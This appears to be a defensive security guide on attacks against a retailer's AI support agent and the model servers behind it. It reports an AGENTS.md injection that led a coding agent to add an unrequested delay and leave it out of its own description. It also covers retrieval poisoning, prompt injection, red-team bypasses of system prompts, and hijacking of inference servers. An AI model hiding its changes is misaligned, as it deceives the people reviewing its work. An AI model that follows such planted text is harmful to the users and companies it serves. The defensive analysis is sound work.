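In the summer of 2026, the security company Symantec set up a *honeypot*, a decoy that records what attackers do to it, and made it look like an AI service without a password. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* reports that the decoy logged more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most were attempts to learn which models it ran, use stolen keys, or find exposed configuration files.

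One set of operators mistook the honeypot, a decoy, for a working model and sent it their agent's full instructions. The agent was to look for new targets, break into websites, steal databases and credentials, and install cryptocurrency miners, for up to 100,000 steps without human approval. The request also described about 74 tools and contained a *jailbreak*, text meant to stop a model from refusing. A day later, a request to decode a script that installed a miner came from another address. The honeypot recorded both requests without running them.

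The instructions are good evidence of what the operators intended, but they don't show that the agent ever completed an attack. The number of requests also doesn't measure the number of attackers, since one operator can use many addresses. Between March and May 2026, the security company Zenity used honeypots to catch three other operators who were also using exposed Ollama and LiteLLM servers to supply the model for their own tools, two of them for automated penetration testing.

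In this kind of abuse, the victim supplies the model's output and pays for the computing, while the tools may run elsewhere. The retailer could be paying for attacks on other companies even if nobody touched its customer records.

### Flaws, patches and stolen secrets

A login does not help if a flaw lets an attacker bypass it. Several recent cases involve LiteLLM, a *gateway* that passes requests from a company's applications to various models. Like an inference server, it handles both prompts and answers. One flaw in 2026 let a user with a login run commands on the gateway's machine, and in some installations a second flaw, in a web library, let attackers do this without a login.

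Microsoft (2026) investigated a break-in that probably used this pair. The attackers copied the gateway process's keys and passwords. They then used one of these, a database login, to collect more keys, and installed a cryptocurrency miner. In a second break-in, at a document-retrieval platform, they changed the application so that it sent them every new provider key an administrator entered. While the altered code was running, replacing the stolen keys would have given the attackers the new ones too.

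Attackers can steal secrets from a server's memory even when no file contains them. *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, from the cloud-security company Wiz, describes attackers who took a gateway's master key from the memory of the running program. According to *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026), the Ollama flaw could leak keys and other users' conversations in the same way. Moving keys out of configuration files is worthwhile, but the server still has to hold a key in memory to use it. How much a thief can do with a stolen key depends on its permissions and how long it remains valid.

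Attackers start on new flaws quickly. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports that the company's sensors recorded the first attempts on a LiteLLM flaw within days of its disclosure, and nearly 600 requests over six weeks. These sensors were decoys, so a particular company might have more or less time before an attack. Installing the latest version is not always enough, either. The same sensors recorded almost 3,000 attempts on another LiteLLM flaw that remained in several releases after an attempted fix.

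The release of a fix can also be a better date to count from than disclosure. The code of these programs is public, and Wiz finds that attackers often build an attack as soon as a fix appears in the code, before the flaw has an official number. Ollama's developers released their fix on 25 February 2026, and Cyera described the flaw on 5 May. A team that waited for the announcement left its server vulnerable for 69 days after the fix was available.

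Many operators wait longer than that to install a fix. Tom's Hardware's *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say* describes a campaign that the network company Lumen had tracked since April 2026. The attackers most likely got into the LiteLLM servers through a flaw that LiteLLM's developers had fixed in April. Wide scanning began only in May, yet the malware was still spreading when Lumen published its findings.

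### Control over every prompt and answer

Whoever controls the inference server can read everything the agent sends it and change everything that comes back. SANS ISC's *The Coding-Agent Trap* describes a honeypot that an outsider found and advertised as a free model. Someone connected a real coding agent to it, and the honeypot received the session history, folder contents and a list of the agent's tools. It did not try to use those tools, but a hostile operator could have.

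Controlling the inference server gives an attacker more than prompt injection does. An injected instruction works only if the model follows it. A tool call is just text in a fixed format, so an attacker who controls the server can write one directly and the agent's program will carry it out. At the retailer, labels on retrieved passages and a better-trained model would not prevent this. The $200 limit on refunds would still hold if the refund system enforces it, because that system is outside the server.

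Encrypting traffic between the agent and the server does not protect against a compromised server, since the server has to decrypt the text. A tester can check for tampering by sending the same prompts to the live server and to a clean copy on another machine, then comparing the tool calls over many runs for persistent differences. This check will miss a server that alters answers only for certain customers.

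### The checks in working order

If the system is already in use, the reviewer checks the server first, because attackers may be using the server now. For a new model file, the reviewer can start at step 4.

1. Try to reach the inference server and any gateway from outside the company, without a password, then repeat the test from an ordinary office computer. If the server is open to the internet, save its list of models, close it, and follow Wiz's advice to treat it as compromised.
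2. Find the exact version of each program and compare it with the project's own release notes. An ordinary vulnerability scanner may report nothing simply because, as Yang and colleagues point out, it has no entry for the software or cannot tell which of two build labels is newer.
3. List every credential that the server's process can read, and test what each one allows. At the retailer, this step would reveal the permission to write to the retrieval store.
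4. Record who published the model file, who converted it and what its hash is. Verify the signature if there is one.
5. Inspect the file before loading it. Confirm the format, look for custom code and extra packages, compare the template with the developer's, and run a scanner.
6. Load the file on an isolated machine that holds no credentials and has no route to the internet. Watch which files the process opens, which programs it starts and which addresses it tries to contact.
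7. Test the model's behaviour with realistic requests and likely trigger phrases, using harmless copies of the agent's tools. Run the same requests on the developer's original and compare the tool calls.

Inspection comes before loading because loading the file runs any malicious code in it. The behavioural test comes last because it takes the most work and a pass proves the least.

If a check fails or is inconclusive, the reviewer should assume the compromise is real and account for its effects when reviewing the next layer.

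| What the attacker has | What it gives them in the next layer | What can still stop them at the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Code that runs when the model file loads | The host's access, including the credential that can write to the retrieval store, and control of the server | Isolation of the host; a credential that can only read |
| An altered template | An instruction to the support agent whenever the trigger appears | Limits that the tools themselves enforce |
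| Backdoored weights | Trained-in answers or tool calls whenever the trigger appears | Limits that the tools themselves enforce |
| A server without a login | Free computing and, on Ollama, the ability to add models | A login; an agent that uses only a model whose hash the retailer has checked |
| A flaw that leaks the server's memory | Keys and other customers' messages | Keys with few permissions and short lives |
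| A flaw that runs code on the server | The host's credential, and every prompt, answer and tool call | Isolation of the host; limits that the tools themselves enforce |

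## Checking what a poisoned retrieval store or an over-permissioned agent makes possible

An attacker can add text to the retailer's retrieval store by using the inference host's credential or submitting an ordinary support ticket. The harm this text can do depends on whether a search retrieves it, how the model responds to it, and what the agent's tools allow.

### What a poisoned passage has to do

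To search a retrieval store, a program converts the question and every stored passage into *embeddings*, lists of numbers that are close together when the texts are similar in meaning. It then fetches the *k* passages closest to the question. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) describes two conditions an attacker must meet to make a chosen question get a chosen wrong answer. A planted passage must be among the *k* retrieved (the *retrieval condition*), and must then lead the model to the attacker's answer (the *generation condition*).

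A copy of the target question closely matches that question but contains no answer, so Zou and colleagues built each passage from the question followed by a short false statement. They planted five passages for each of 100 questions in three public collections, and also tested the question and the false statement separately.

| Collection | Passages in it | Attack success, full passage | Question only | False statement only |
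|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2.7 million | 97% | 3% | 69% |
| HotpotQA | 5.2 million | 99% | 6% | 100% |
| MS-MARCO | 8.8 million | 91% | 2% | 57% |

The searches returned every copy of the question, but these copies almost never changed the answer. The false statement alone changed it much more often. On HotpotQA it worked as well as the full passage, because it was already similar enough to the question for the search to return it. An attacker may therefore succeed just by writing a plausible page on the right subject. A large collection gave little protection, since a planted passage competes mainly with other passages on the same subject.

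The experiment favoured the attacker in one respect, because the system fetched five passages per question and the five planted ones could be all the model received. *CorruptRAG*, the attack in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), needs only one passage per question. That passage describes the correct answer as outdated, which may lead the model to disregard the genuine passages beside it.

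Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, tested one version of this attack on four designs using the same model. Each test had one planted passage among 2.68 million. In a system that searched once and then answered, the attack succeeded on 82% of the questions that the system had answered correctly without it. The rate fell to 44% when an agent could search again for supporting evidence. It fell to 24% in a system that compared about 2,600 related passages by writing code, although Korn could not tell how much of the drop came from better reasoning and how much from the number of true passages. In a system where copies of the model debated the evidence, the attack succeeded on 46% of questions, but the system also failed to give a definite answer to 41% of questions when nobody was attacking it.

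The retailer's support agent uses tools, but its program searches the store only once, before the model runs. In that respect it resembles the weakest design in Korn's test.

Korn also planted ordinary false passages, written without any attempt to influence the search. The results show how the two conditions combine:

P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(wrong answer, given retrieved)

In the search-once system, the search returned the false passage for 61.5% of questions, and the model then gave the wrong answer about 49% of the time. Multiplying these rates gives an attack success rate of 30%, close to the 31% that Korn measured. A defender can lower the success rate by reducing either one. The agent that could search again gave the wrong answer only 15% of the time after retrieving the passage, so the attack succeeded on about 9% of questions. These passages also resemble honest mistakes, such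 as an old refund policy that nobody deleted, so the retailer would have reason to test its retrieval store even without attackers.

### Filters that recognise the test

The most common published defence is a filter that examines each retrieved passage before the model reads it. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) found that many of these filters were tested on poisoned passages that were easy to detect. The code that Zou and colleagues released starts each planted passage with an exact copy of the target question. Of 21 published evaluations of defences, at least eight used passages with that copied question, and five others used passages that stood out for their length or repetition.

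Kumar and Sahaym deleted the question from the original planted passages and changed nothing else. Searches still returned 93% of the passages for their target questions, but the share that one filter, RAGuard, missed rose from 19% to 76%. Another filter, part of a system called TrustRAG, caught every planted passage in a medical collection, but missed 83% after the researchers padded them to normal length with meaningless filler.

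A filter can also catch poisoned passages by rejecting many passages of every kind. In these tests, one that looked for contradictions between passages blocked 42% of clean ones, and 12 of the 21 evaluations did not report the share of clean passages blocked by the filter as deployed. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* is a preprint, and its RAGuard results come from the researchers' own reimplementation, so the exact rates may differ for the original software. An attacker who knew how Kumar and Sahaym's own detector worked got 98% of poisoned passages past it, so they do not offer a better filter.

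### False facts and planted instructions

These experiments mostly concern *false facts*, untrue statements that the model accepts and repeats. A *planted instruction* is a prompt injection in the store, such as the last line of the kettle ticket.

Suppose the retailer's store supplied only a chatbot with no tools. A passage that gave the wrong refund period would still mislead customers, but a passage containing an instruction to email customer records could at most spoil an answer, because nothing in the system could send an email. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes tools as the step that turns manipulation from a source of incorrect text into a source of incorrect actions.

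A false fact can cost the retailer more when an agent acts on it, because the agent may pay an undeserved refund instead of just promising one. The agent is still doing the job the retailer gave it, but badly. A planted instruction can make the agent do a job nobody assigned, such as exporting 400 records in response to a question about descaling.

Planted instructions and false facts also need different checks. A reviewer can search for text that seems to address a model, although an attacker can disguise it. A false fact looks like any other sentence, and CorruptRAG's passages even look like corrections, which a well-run wiki should contain. The reviewer can find a false refund period only by comparing it with the official policy.

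### Who can write to the store, and for how long

| Who or what can write | Route | When the passage disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Any member of the public | A support ticket, which the nightly job copies | When staff delete the ticket and the job deletes its copy |
| Staff, or anyone with a stolen staff login | A wiki page, which the nightly job copies | When someone corrects the page and the job replaces its copy |
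| The support agent | An edit to the wiki | When someone corrects the page, unless the agent makes the same edit again |
| Any program on the inference host that obtains the cloud credential | Directly into the index | When staff delete the passage or rebuild the index from its sources |
| The nightly job and the store's administrators | Directly into the index | When staff delete the passage or rebuild the index from its sources |

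Every new source adds to the list of people who can write to the retrieval store. If the retailer added manufacturers' manuals from the web, anyone who could edit those sites could also add text to it.

How long poisoned text stays in the index depends on how the nightly job works. If the job only adds new documents, a deleted ticket stays in the index indefinitely. If it rebuilds the index each night, a passage written to the index with the stolen credential lasts less than a day, but a poisoned ticket is indexed again every night until someone deletes it. A planted passage can also remain after its source is deleted if the support agent has copied it to the wiki.

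A message typed into a chat normally affects one conversation. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that planted content can persist across queries and sessions, so an unreliable attack gets many attempts. In the invented reruns of the kettle incident, labelling retrieved text reduced how often the agent followed the planted instruction to 3 in 100 runs. If ten questions a day bring up the ticket and each is an independent trial, the chance that the agent follows the instruction at least once is 26% (1 − 0.97¹⁰) on the first day and 88% by the end of a week.

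### Three kinds of excess

An agent is *over-permissioned* if it has access its task does not need. The broader term *excessive agency* also covers what an agent may do without asking. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* divides it into three kinds: excess functionality (tools the task does not need), excess permissions and excess autonomy. Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third in the 2026 edition of OWASP's list of LLM risks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

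OWASP describes an assistant that summarises incoming email through a plugin that can also send messages. An attacker emails the user a hidden instruction, and the assistant forwards private mail. The developer could have prevented this with a plugin that only reads, a login that only permits reading, or required user approval for every outgoing message.

| Excess | At the retailer | Possible repair |
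|---|---|---|
| Tools | The agent can publish wiki edits, though answering customers requires only reading | Replace the editing tool with one that suggests a change to staff |
| Permissions | The agent's account can read 50,000 customer records, though each case concerns one customer | Limit each query to the customer on the open ticket |
| Autonomy | Emails and refunds go out before a person has seen them | Require approval for unusual recipients and larger refunds |

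The reviewer should look for each kind separately, because fixing one may leave the others in place. Even if the retailer limited the agent to one customer record at a time, the agent could still publish a false refund policy.

Agents usually accumulate excess permissions gradually. In its July 2026 guidance on *least privilege* (giving each identity only the access its task needs), Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent a broad role for reading. When the team later wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, they add broad write access instead of redesigning the role. Microsoft recommends giving each agent its own identity, a named human owner and roles matched to small tasks, such as creating a draft ticket. Extra access should expire when the work that required it ends, and every downstream system should recheck permissions on each call.

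Microsoft also advises teams to examine permissions in combination, because permissions that are each reasonable alone can together allow serious harm. In the kettle incident, the permissions to read customer records and send email were one such combination.

### The confused deputy

An agent with wide permissions can become the "confusable deputy" that David C warned about. The term "confused deputy" comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), a "nearly true story" about a company that rented out computer time. Customers could run the company's compiler and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler had permission to write usage statistics in a protected directory, where the company also kept its billing file. When a customer named the billing file, the compiler overwrote it. The compiler had both the customer's authority and its own, and had no way to determine which applied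 to that file name.

*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) reduces the problem to four conditions: a user lacks a privilege, the deputy has it, the user sends the deputy a request, and the deputy uses the privilege as a result. The kettle incident meets all four, with the stranger as the user and the support agent as the deputy. The database could confirm that the agent's account was allowed to read the records, but it had no information about who had asked the agent for them.

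Unlike Hardy's customer, the stranger never dealt with the deputy directly. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) identifies this as one way agents differ from older deputies, because the request arrives as content in a document, email or tool response. The agent's decision to act on the request is also probabilistic, and the authority behind the action may pass through several people and programs.

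That difference limits how much the usual fix helps, which is to make the agent act with the permissions of the person it is serving. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an employee who asks an agent for everyone's salary. The request fails if the agent uses the employee's permissions instead of its own. At the retailer, the same rule would stop a customer from reading a stranger's order. In the kettle incident, the agent could still read the customer's own record, because she is entitled to see it, and that one record would leak unless the email tool also checked the recipient.

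Developers cannot assume that their software checks whether the values in an agent's tool call are authorised. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined the public code of three widely used kits for building agents: LangChain with LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's toolkit for payments. All three limit which tools an agent can call, but none makes this check by default. In a demonstration with a simulated merchant, LangChain carried out a call that redirected payouts to an attacker's account, because the account number was in the correct format.

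Mellafe Zuvic also reports tests of 27 models in which planted text presented unauthorised calls as part of the user's task. On average, cheaper models suited to high-volume work attempted the calls 60% of the time, and flagship models 19%. These figures count attempts in a test environment, not actual breaches. Mellafe Zuvic proposes a control that checks each call against rules the model cannot change and denies anything the rules do not cover. It blocked all 48 prepared attempts to get around it. This result comes from the tool's own developer, but the design is sensible because the rules still hold if the model is completely fooled.

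### What NVIDIA's red team found

A *red team* attacks systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. NVIDIA's red team assessed a range of agents over six months, and the company's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* (2026) describes four recurring failures.

- People could use an agent without being specifically authorised to. Some agents held individual employees' credentials but answered anyone on the internal network.
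- Tools allowed the agent to run arbitrary code. Even routine commands that install a package or run a test can do this if an attacker influences what they install or run.
- Nothing restricted the agent's outgoing network connections, so the testers could send data out or connect directly to its machine.
- Passwords and keys were readable from inside the agent's environment.

NVIDIA does not say how many agents it tested or how many had each failure, so its findings cannot show how common the failures are elsewhere, though they do show how the failures affect each other. Network restrictions slowed the testers down, but they still got some keys by persuading the agent to print them in the chat.

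The support agent has no tool for running commands, so the code failure does not apply to it directly. Restricting who can use it would help less than at most companies, because it exists to read messages from the public. A network block would not have stopped the kettle leak, because the agent sent the records through an email service it was supposed to use.

The testers often found that developers had relied on a system prompt telling the model to avoid risky behaviour, or on a second model to judge its inputs or outputs. The testers got past both, sometimes just by claiming to be administrators or to be debugging. NVIDIA therefore recommends fixed limits outside the model as the first line of defence. It also suggests one of its own products and a competing option for isolating agents, but the argument for limits outside the model does not depend on either.

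An earlier NVIDIA test, described in *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), used a small project with a malicious *dependency*, an outside package that a program relies on. When the dependency ran, it rewrote the file of standing instructions that a coding agent reads at the start of a task. OpenAI's coding agent Codex then added an unrequested five-minute delay to the program. The planted instructions also told Codex to leave the delay out of its description of the change.

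Such a file is like a passage that every search returns, so it already meets the retrieval condition and only the model's response is uncertain.

OpenAI replied that the attack did not significantly increase the risk beyond that of a compromised dependency. This objection is reasonable, because the attacker must already be able to run code in the project, which is enough to do plenty of damage. NVIDIA acknowledges this prerequisite but regards control of the agent as a new dimension of the risk. Controlling the agent adds little if the dependency can already reach the same files and keys, but it adds more if the agent can also submit changes that colleagues tend to trust. The retailer should therefore check which programs can alter its support agent's system prompt.

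### The checks in working order

The reviewer starts with the store, since its contents determine what the agent reads. Tests with planted text should use a separate copy of the system with invented customers.

1. List everyone who can write to the store, including through its sources. The store's permission settings can mislead here, because they may name only the nightly job and not the thousands of people whose tickets it copies.
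2. Submit a harmless ticket about an invented product. Ask about the product after the nightly job has run, then delete the ticket and keep asking until the passage stops appearing. Try several wordings, because a passage that one question misses may come up for another.
3. Match every passage in the index to a source document, and compare refund periods and other important facts with the official versions. A genuine source does not make a passage safe. The ticket in the kettle incident was a real ticket.
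4. Test any filter on poisoned passages of normal length that do not contain the target question, and on clean passages too. A high detection rate may hide a filter that staff will soon turn off. If it blocks 10% of clean passages, it will remove one from an average search that returns ten.
5. Compare the agent's tools with its duties, using the live configuration. The design document may omit a tool that a developer tried, replaced and never disconnected.
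6. Use the agent's service account without the model. Try to read another customer's record and to email an outside address. If the reviewer only asks the agent to do these things in chat, a polite refusal can look like a permission limit.
7. Send each tool correctly formatted calls with values it should reject, such as another customer's order number or a refund of $201. Then repeat a permitted call. A refund system that rejects $201 may still pay $200 fifty times, for a total of $10,000.
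8. Look at what staff see when they approve an action. Approval gives little protection if they see only the model's summary, which could omit the harmful part. They need the recipient, amount and other values from the tool call itself.
9. Plant a harmless instruction in the test store and run the agent many times. If it never follows the instruction in 100 runs, the true rate could still be about 3%, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ is roughly 5%. Vary the wording as well. One model in Mellafe Zuvic's figures never attempted the unauthorised action when the planted text demanded it crudely, but did so in 57% of trials when the text made it seem necessary for the user's task.

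## Finding the chains and estimating their likelihood

The checks on the four layers give the retailer a list of facts, such as "the nightly job copies public tickets into the store" and "the inference host's credential can write to the store". An *attack graph* joins these facts into routes, so a reviewer can see when two tolerable findings are on the same route.

### Where the method comes from

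Red teams used to draw attack graphs by hand, which was tedious and became impractical beyond about a hundred nodes. Sheyner and colleagues automated the work in 2002, in a paper that later opened Longstaff and Wing's *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project* (2004), a report for the US Air Force. They define an attack graph as a set of states, the transitions between them, the initial states, and the success states in which the intruder has reached the goal. Each transition is one attack step, with preconditions that must hold before it and effects that hold afterwards.

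The test network had two computers behind a firewall and four kinds of attack step. A *model checker*, a program that searches for any sequence of events that breaks a stated rule, built the graph in about five seconds. With two more computers and four more kinds of step, the graph grew to 5,948 nodes and 68,364 connections and took two hours to build.

The graph grew so fast because each node described the state of the whole network at one moment. Twenty yes-or-no conditions can combine into about a million states. *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis* (2002) warned that attack graphs can easily become far too large, even though they merge states that several routes share.

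*MulVAL* (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005) tracks individual facts instead of whole states. Each rule gives one conclusion and the conditions that together produce it, and the tool applies the rules until it can derive nothing new. It analysed a simulated network of 2,000 machines in about 16 seconds.

The tool saves this time by assuming *monotonicity*, which means that an attacker who gains one ability never loses another. The assumption does not always hold at the retailer, where, for instance, a nightly rebuild of the index deletes any passage that an attacker wrote there directly. A graph that ignores this will show some routes as open for longer than they are, which is a safer mistake than omitting them.

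On a real network with 700 users, MulVAL found four known flaws on the workstations, but only one let an outsider reach protected files. The other three required an account on the machine, which only trusted users had. The administrators fixed only the flaw that outsiders could use and avoided a restart that would have interrupted everyone's work.

Researchers still build on MulVAL. *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting* (2026) keeps its reasoning engine and uses a language model to draft the rules. In *ATAG*, Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues (2025) added facts about AI agents, such as which agent receives the user's input and whether two agents communicate directly or through a stored memory. They tried ATAG on a trip planner and an email responder, and it produced multi-step routes to data theft in multi-agent systems. The new facts describe agents, tools and channels,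 so a team that wants to include the inference host would also need MulVAL's older facts about machines.

### Building the graph for the support assistant

The retailer doesn't need special software for a system this small. The reviewer starts by writing down the harm in one sentence: "Customer records reach an address outside the company by email." Then they work backwards, asking which conditions would produce that harm, what would produce each condition, and so on until they reach facts that someone can test. Working backwards keeps irrelevant weaknesses out of the graph. The $200 refund limit, for example, doesn't contribute to this harm.

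Each step specifies the conditions it needs and the condition it yields. A step needs all of its conditions to hold at once, so they are joined by AND. If two steps yield the same condition, either one is enough, so they are joined by OR.

| Route | Needs all of these | Yields |
|---|---|---|
| A | A stranger submits a ticket that contains an instruction; the nightly job copies it | Planted text in the store |
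| B | The retailer accepts a malicious model file; its code runs on the inference host | Attacker's code on the host |
| B | Attacker's code on the host; a credential there that can write to the store | Planted text in the store |
| A and B | Planted text in the store; a customer's question that brings it up | Planted text in the model's input |
| A and B | Planted text in the model's input; a model that treats it as an instruction | Tool calls chosen by the attacker |
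| A and B | Tool calls chosen by the attacker; an account that can read other customers' records; an email tool that accepts outside addresses | Customer records emailed out |

Written in MulVAL's style, the two ways of getting text into the store look like this:

```
textInStore :- ticketSubmitted, jobCopiesTickets.
textInStore :- codeOnHost, credentialCanWrite.
```

The symbol ":-" means "follows from", and a comma means AND. The two lines have the same conclusion, which makes them alternatives.

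The reviewer should also read the table forwards and ask what else each condition makes possible. An attacker's code on the inference host can use the credential, and it can also change the server's answers, including the tool calls in them. Route B therefore has a shortcut from the host to the attacker's tool calls. Removing the credential's write permission would close the path through the store but leave this shortcut open.

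Steps in the same route can be far apart in time. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, notes that content planted in a retrieval store, a dependency or an agent's memory may take effect only at a later retrieval, installation or update.

### Cascade's search for chains

MulVAL's original rules cover machines, programs and networks. *Cascade* (Banerjee et al.) extends the search to AI systems. It collects 100 papers on attacks against models, 100 published software flaws and a set of attacks on hardware, and sorts them by what each attack achieves and what the attacker must already be able to do.

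They define three levels of attacker. A remote attacker can only send queries or add files, a privileged attacker controls part of the system, such as the retrieval store, and a hardware attacker can interfere with the machine. A successful step can raise an attacker to another level. In Route B, for example, someone who has only published a file on a public hub ends up able to write to the retailer's store.

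Cascade takes a goal and a level of attacker, uses a language model to propose a sequence of attacks, then tries the sequence on the running system and revises it until it works or time runs out. If time runs out, a chain may still exist. An attack graph with no route to the goal is stronger evidence that there is no chain, because it excludes every combination of the steps its rules describe. But a graph can't show whether a step works in practice, so a reviewer who has drawn one should still test its most worrying steps on a copy of the system.

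Banerjee and colleagues announce two attacks but report success rates only for the one that gets a harmful request past a safety filter. They give no rate for the attack that sends users' data to a malicious application, so the retailer can't use the paper's figures for route A or B.

### From a web page to an agent

A flaw in NVIDIA's NemoClaw, disclosed in August 2026, shows how a chain can run through the inference server without a retrieval store. NemoClaw runs an agent called OpenClaw inside a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits which files, processes and network connections the agent can reach. The model can run on the developer's machine through Ollama, an inference server that has no login.

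*Drive-By Agent Hijacking* (Itach and Luz, 2026) showed that one visit to a malicious web page could give an attacker control of a model server. The attacker could then alter the model's chat template.

| Needs all of these | Yields |
|---|---|
| The developer visits the attacker's page; the model server accepts connections from beyond its own machine; the browser lets the page reach it | Control of the model server |
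| A device on the same local network; the same open server | Control of the model server |
| Control of the model server; a server that lets any caller change a model's template | An extra instruction in every system prompt |
| An agent that uses the altered model; a model that follows the instruction | An agent that acts for the attacker, with whatever access it has |

The first two rows are alternatives, so a developer who never visited a malicious page could still be attacked from another device in the office.

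NemoClaw's sandboxed agent couldn't reach Ollama at its default address, so NemoClaw made Ollama listen on every network connection. That setting switched off one of Ollama's two checks on requests from web pages, and a long-known browser technique called DNS rebinding got past the other. The installation message still gave the address as "localhost", meaning the developer's own machine. A reviewer who copied that address into an attack graph would have recorded a false fact. Testing the connection from another computer would have revealed that the server was open.

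Most parts of the attack were old. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia NemoClaw flaw let attackers poison the model* (2026) quotes a security executive who said that DNS rebinding was more than a decade old and that aiming it at a local model server was new. Another executive pointed out that Ollama's developers had strengthened its defences against this kind of attack in 2024. NemoClaw's setting undid part of that work.

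NVIDIA's assessment of the flaw omits the middle of the chain. eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026) reports that the company scored it 8.1 out of 10 and listed information disclosure and denial of service as the possible effects. The vulnerability record, copied in stack.watch's *NVIDIA NemoClaw*, rates the effect on integrity as "none", although Itach and Luz changed the model's template and the change lasted across conversations. A reviewer who took each flaw's effects from its official record would miss the altered template and leave the route to the agent out of the graph.

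The record also describes an attack from a nearby network that needs no action by the user, which matches the second row of the table rather than the web page in the first. The version number is ambiguous too, because NVIDIA lists 0.0.25 as both affected and fixed. eSecurity Planet advises administrators to confirm that their copy contains the specific code change.

In the demonstration, the agent followed an instruction in the altered template and added a harmless marker to its reply. This shows that every link can work in the configuration tested, but not how often an attacker would succeed or how much damage would follow. Itach and Luz work for Oasis Security, which sells products for managing the identities of software and agents, so the company benefits from attention to the problem, though NVIDIA did issue a fix.

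### Calculating route A

Once the graph exists, the reviewer can estimate how likely each route is. The illustrative figures here assume that a stranger has submitted one ticket with a planted instruction, and that customers ask 100 questions before anyone deletes it.

- The chance that the nightly job copies the ticket into the store is 0.9.
- The chance that a given question brings it up is 0.3.
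- The chance that the model follows it, once retrieved, is 0.1.

The agent can access other customers' records and email anyone. These are facts about the system, so each condition has a probability of 1. If the retailer removed either permission, that probability would become 0 and this route would no longer work.

For steps joined by AND, the reviewer multiplies the chance of each step given that the earlier ones have happened. Once the ticket is in the store, each question therefore has a 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 chance of causing the leak. If the questions are independent, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 minus the chance that all 100 fail:

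P(at least one success, once in the store) = 1 − (1 − 0.03)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

P(route A) = 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.86

The 0.9 stays outside the power because the job copies the ticket only once. Putting it inside would treat the job as making a new decision for every question. The result would be 0.94, which is impossible because the route cannot succeed more often than the ticket gets into the store.

The figure of 0.86 depends heavily on the word "independent". Suppose instead that the model either always or never follows a particular text, and that one text in ten is of the kind it always follows. The average is still 0.1, but repetition no longer helps the attacker. The ticket is almost certain to come up at least once in 100 questions, and then it either works or doesn't:

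P(route A) = 0.9 × 0.1 ≈ 0.09

Real models probably fall between these extremes. The average alone cannot tell the reviewer where.

| How the model responds to planted text | Average chance of following it | Route A |
|---|---|---|
| Every text has a fresh 10% chance at each reading | 0.1 | 0.86 |
| One text in five works half the time, and the rest never work | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| One text in ten always works, and the rest never work | 0.1 | 0.09 |

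The retailer can find out which case applies by having testers write 20 differently worded instructions and run each one 20 times on a copy of the system. If the average success rate is 0.1, about 40 of the 400 runs should succeed in every case. If the successes are spread evenly, at about two per instruction, the estimate should be near 0.86. If two instructions account for all 40, it should be near 0.09. Running one instruction 400 times, or 400 instructions once each, would not distinguish the cases.

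The lower figure also understates the risk, because a stranger can submit more than one ticket. If ten tickets with different wording each have an independent 0.09 chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.91¹⁰, or about 0.61. Limiting the number of tickets per person would help, though an attacker could use several names.

### Calculating route B

Route B begins with two uncertain steps. Say there is a 0.02 chance that the retailer accepts a malicious model file during the same period, and a 0.5 chance that the file's code then runs on the inference host. The chance of both is 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01. The credential is on the host and can write to the store, so those conditions each have a probability of 1, and the attacker doesn't need the nightly job.

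The rest of the route is the same as in route A. The total is about 0.0095 (0.01 × 0.95) if the questions are independent, and 0.001 (0.01 × 0.1) if the model always or never follows the text.

These figures assume that the attacker plants one passage and it stays in the store for all 100 questions. A nightly rebuild could remove it after a day. If customers asked ten questions that day, the chance with independent questions would fall to 0.01 × (1 − 0.97¹⁰), or about 0.0026. But code still running on the host could write the passage again the next night. It could also plant hundreds of passages with different subjects and wording, which would raise both the chance of retrieval and the chance that at least one of them works.

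The likelihood of route B cannot exceed 0.01, however good the attacker is at the later steps, because those steps all depend on the first two. The shortcut through the server's answers has the same upper limit. Finding this limit is often easier than estimating every step, and it may be enough for a decision.

To combine the routes, the reviewer adds their chances of success and subtracts the chance that both succeed. This overlap is hard to calculate because the routes share their last steps. It makes little difference here because, if the questions are independent, the combined chance must lie between 0.86 (route A alone) and 0.87 (the sum of the two).

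### Safeguards that fail together

Suppose the retailer adds a filter that screens retrieved passages and a second model that checks outgoing emails. Each misses a planted instruction 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, both miss the same attack 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), and an engineer might report that the pair stops 99% of attacks.

But both safeguards may use the same underlying model, so wording that fools one may fool the other. A *common-cause failure* is the failure of several safeguards at once because they depend on the same thing. If 30% of each safeguard's failures come from a shared cause, then of the 0.1 failure rate, 0.03 is shared and 0.07 belongs to each safeguard separately. Both fail when the shared cause occurs or when the two separate failures happen to coincide:

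P(both fail) ≈ 0.03 + 0.07 × 0.07 ≈ 0.035

That is three and a half times the figure for independent safeguards. Adding a third safeguard of the same kind would make almost no difference, because the probability of all three failing together would still be about 0.03. Reducing the shared portion works better. If the retailer rebuilt the email check on a different model and cut the shared portion from 30% to 15%, the probability of both safeguards failing together would be about 0.022, lower than with three safeguards that share the original weakness.

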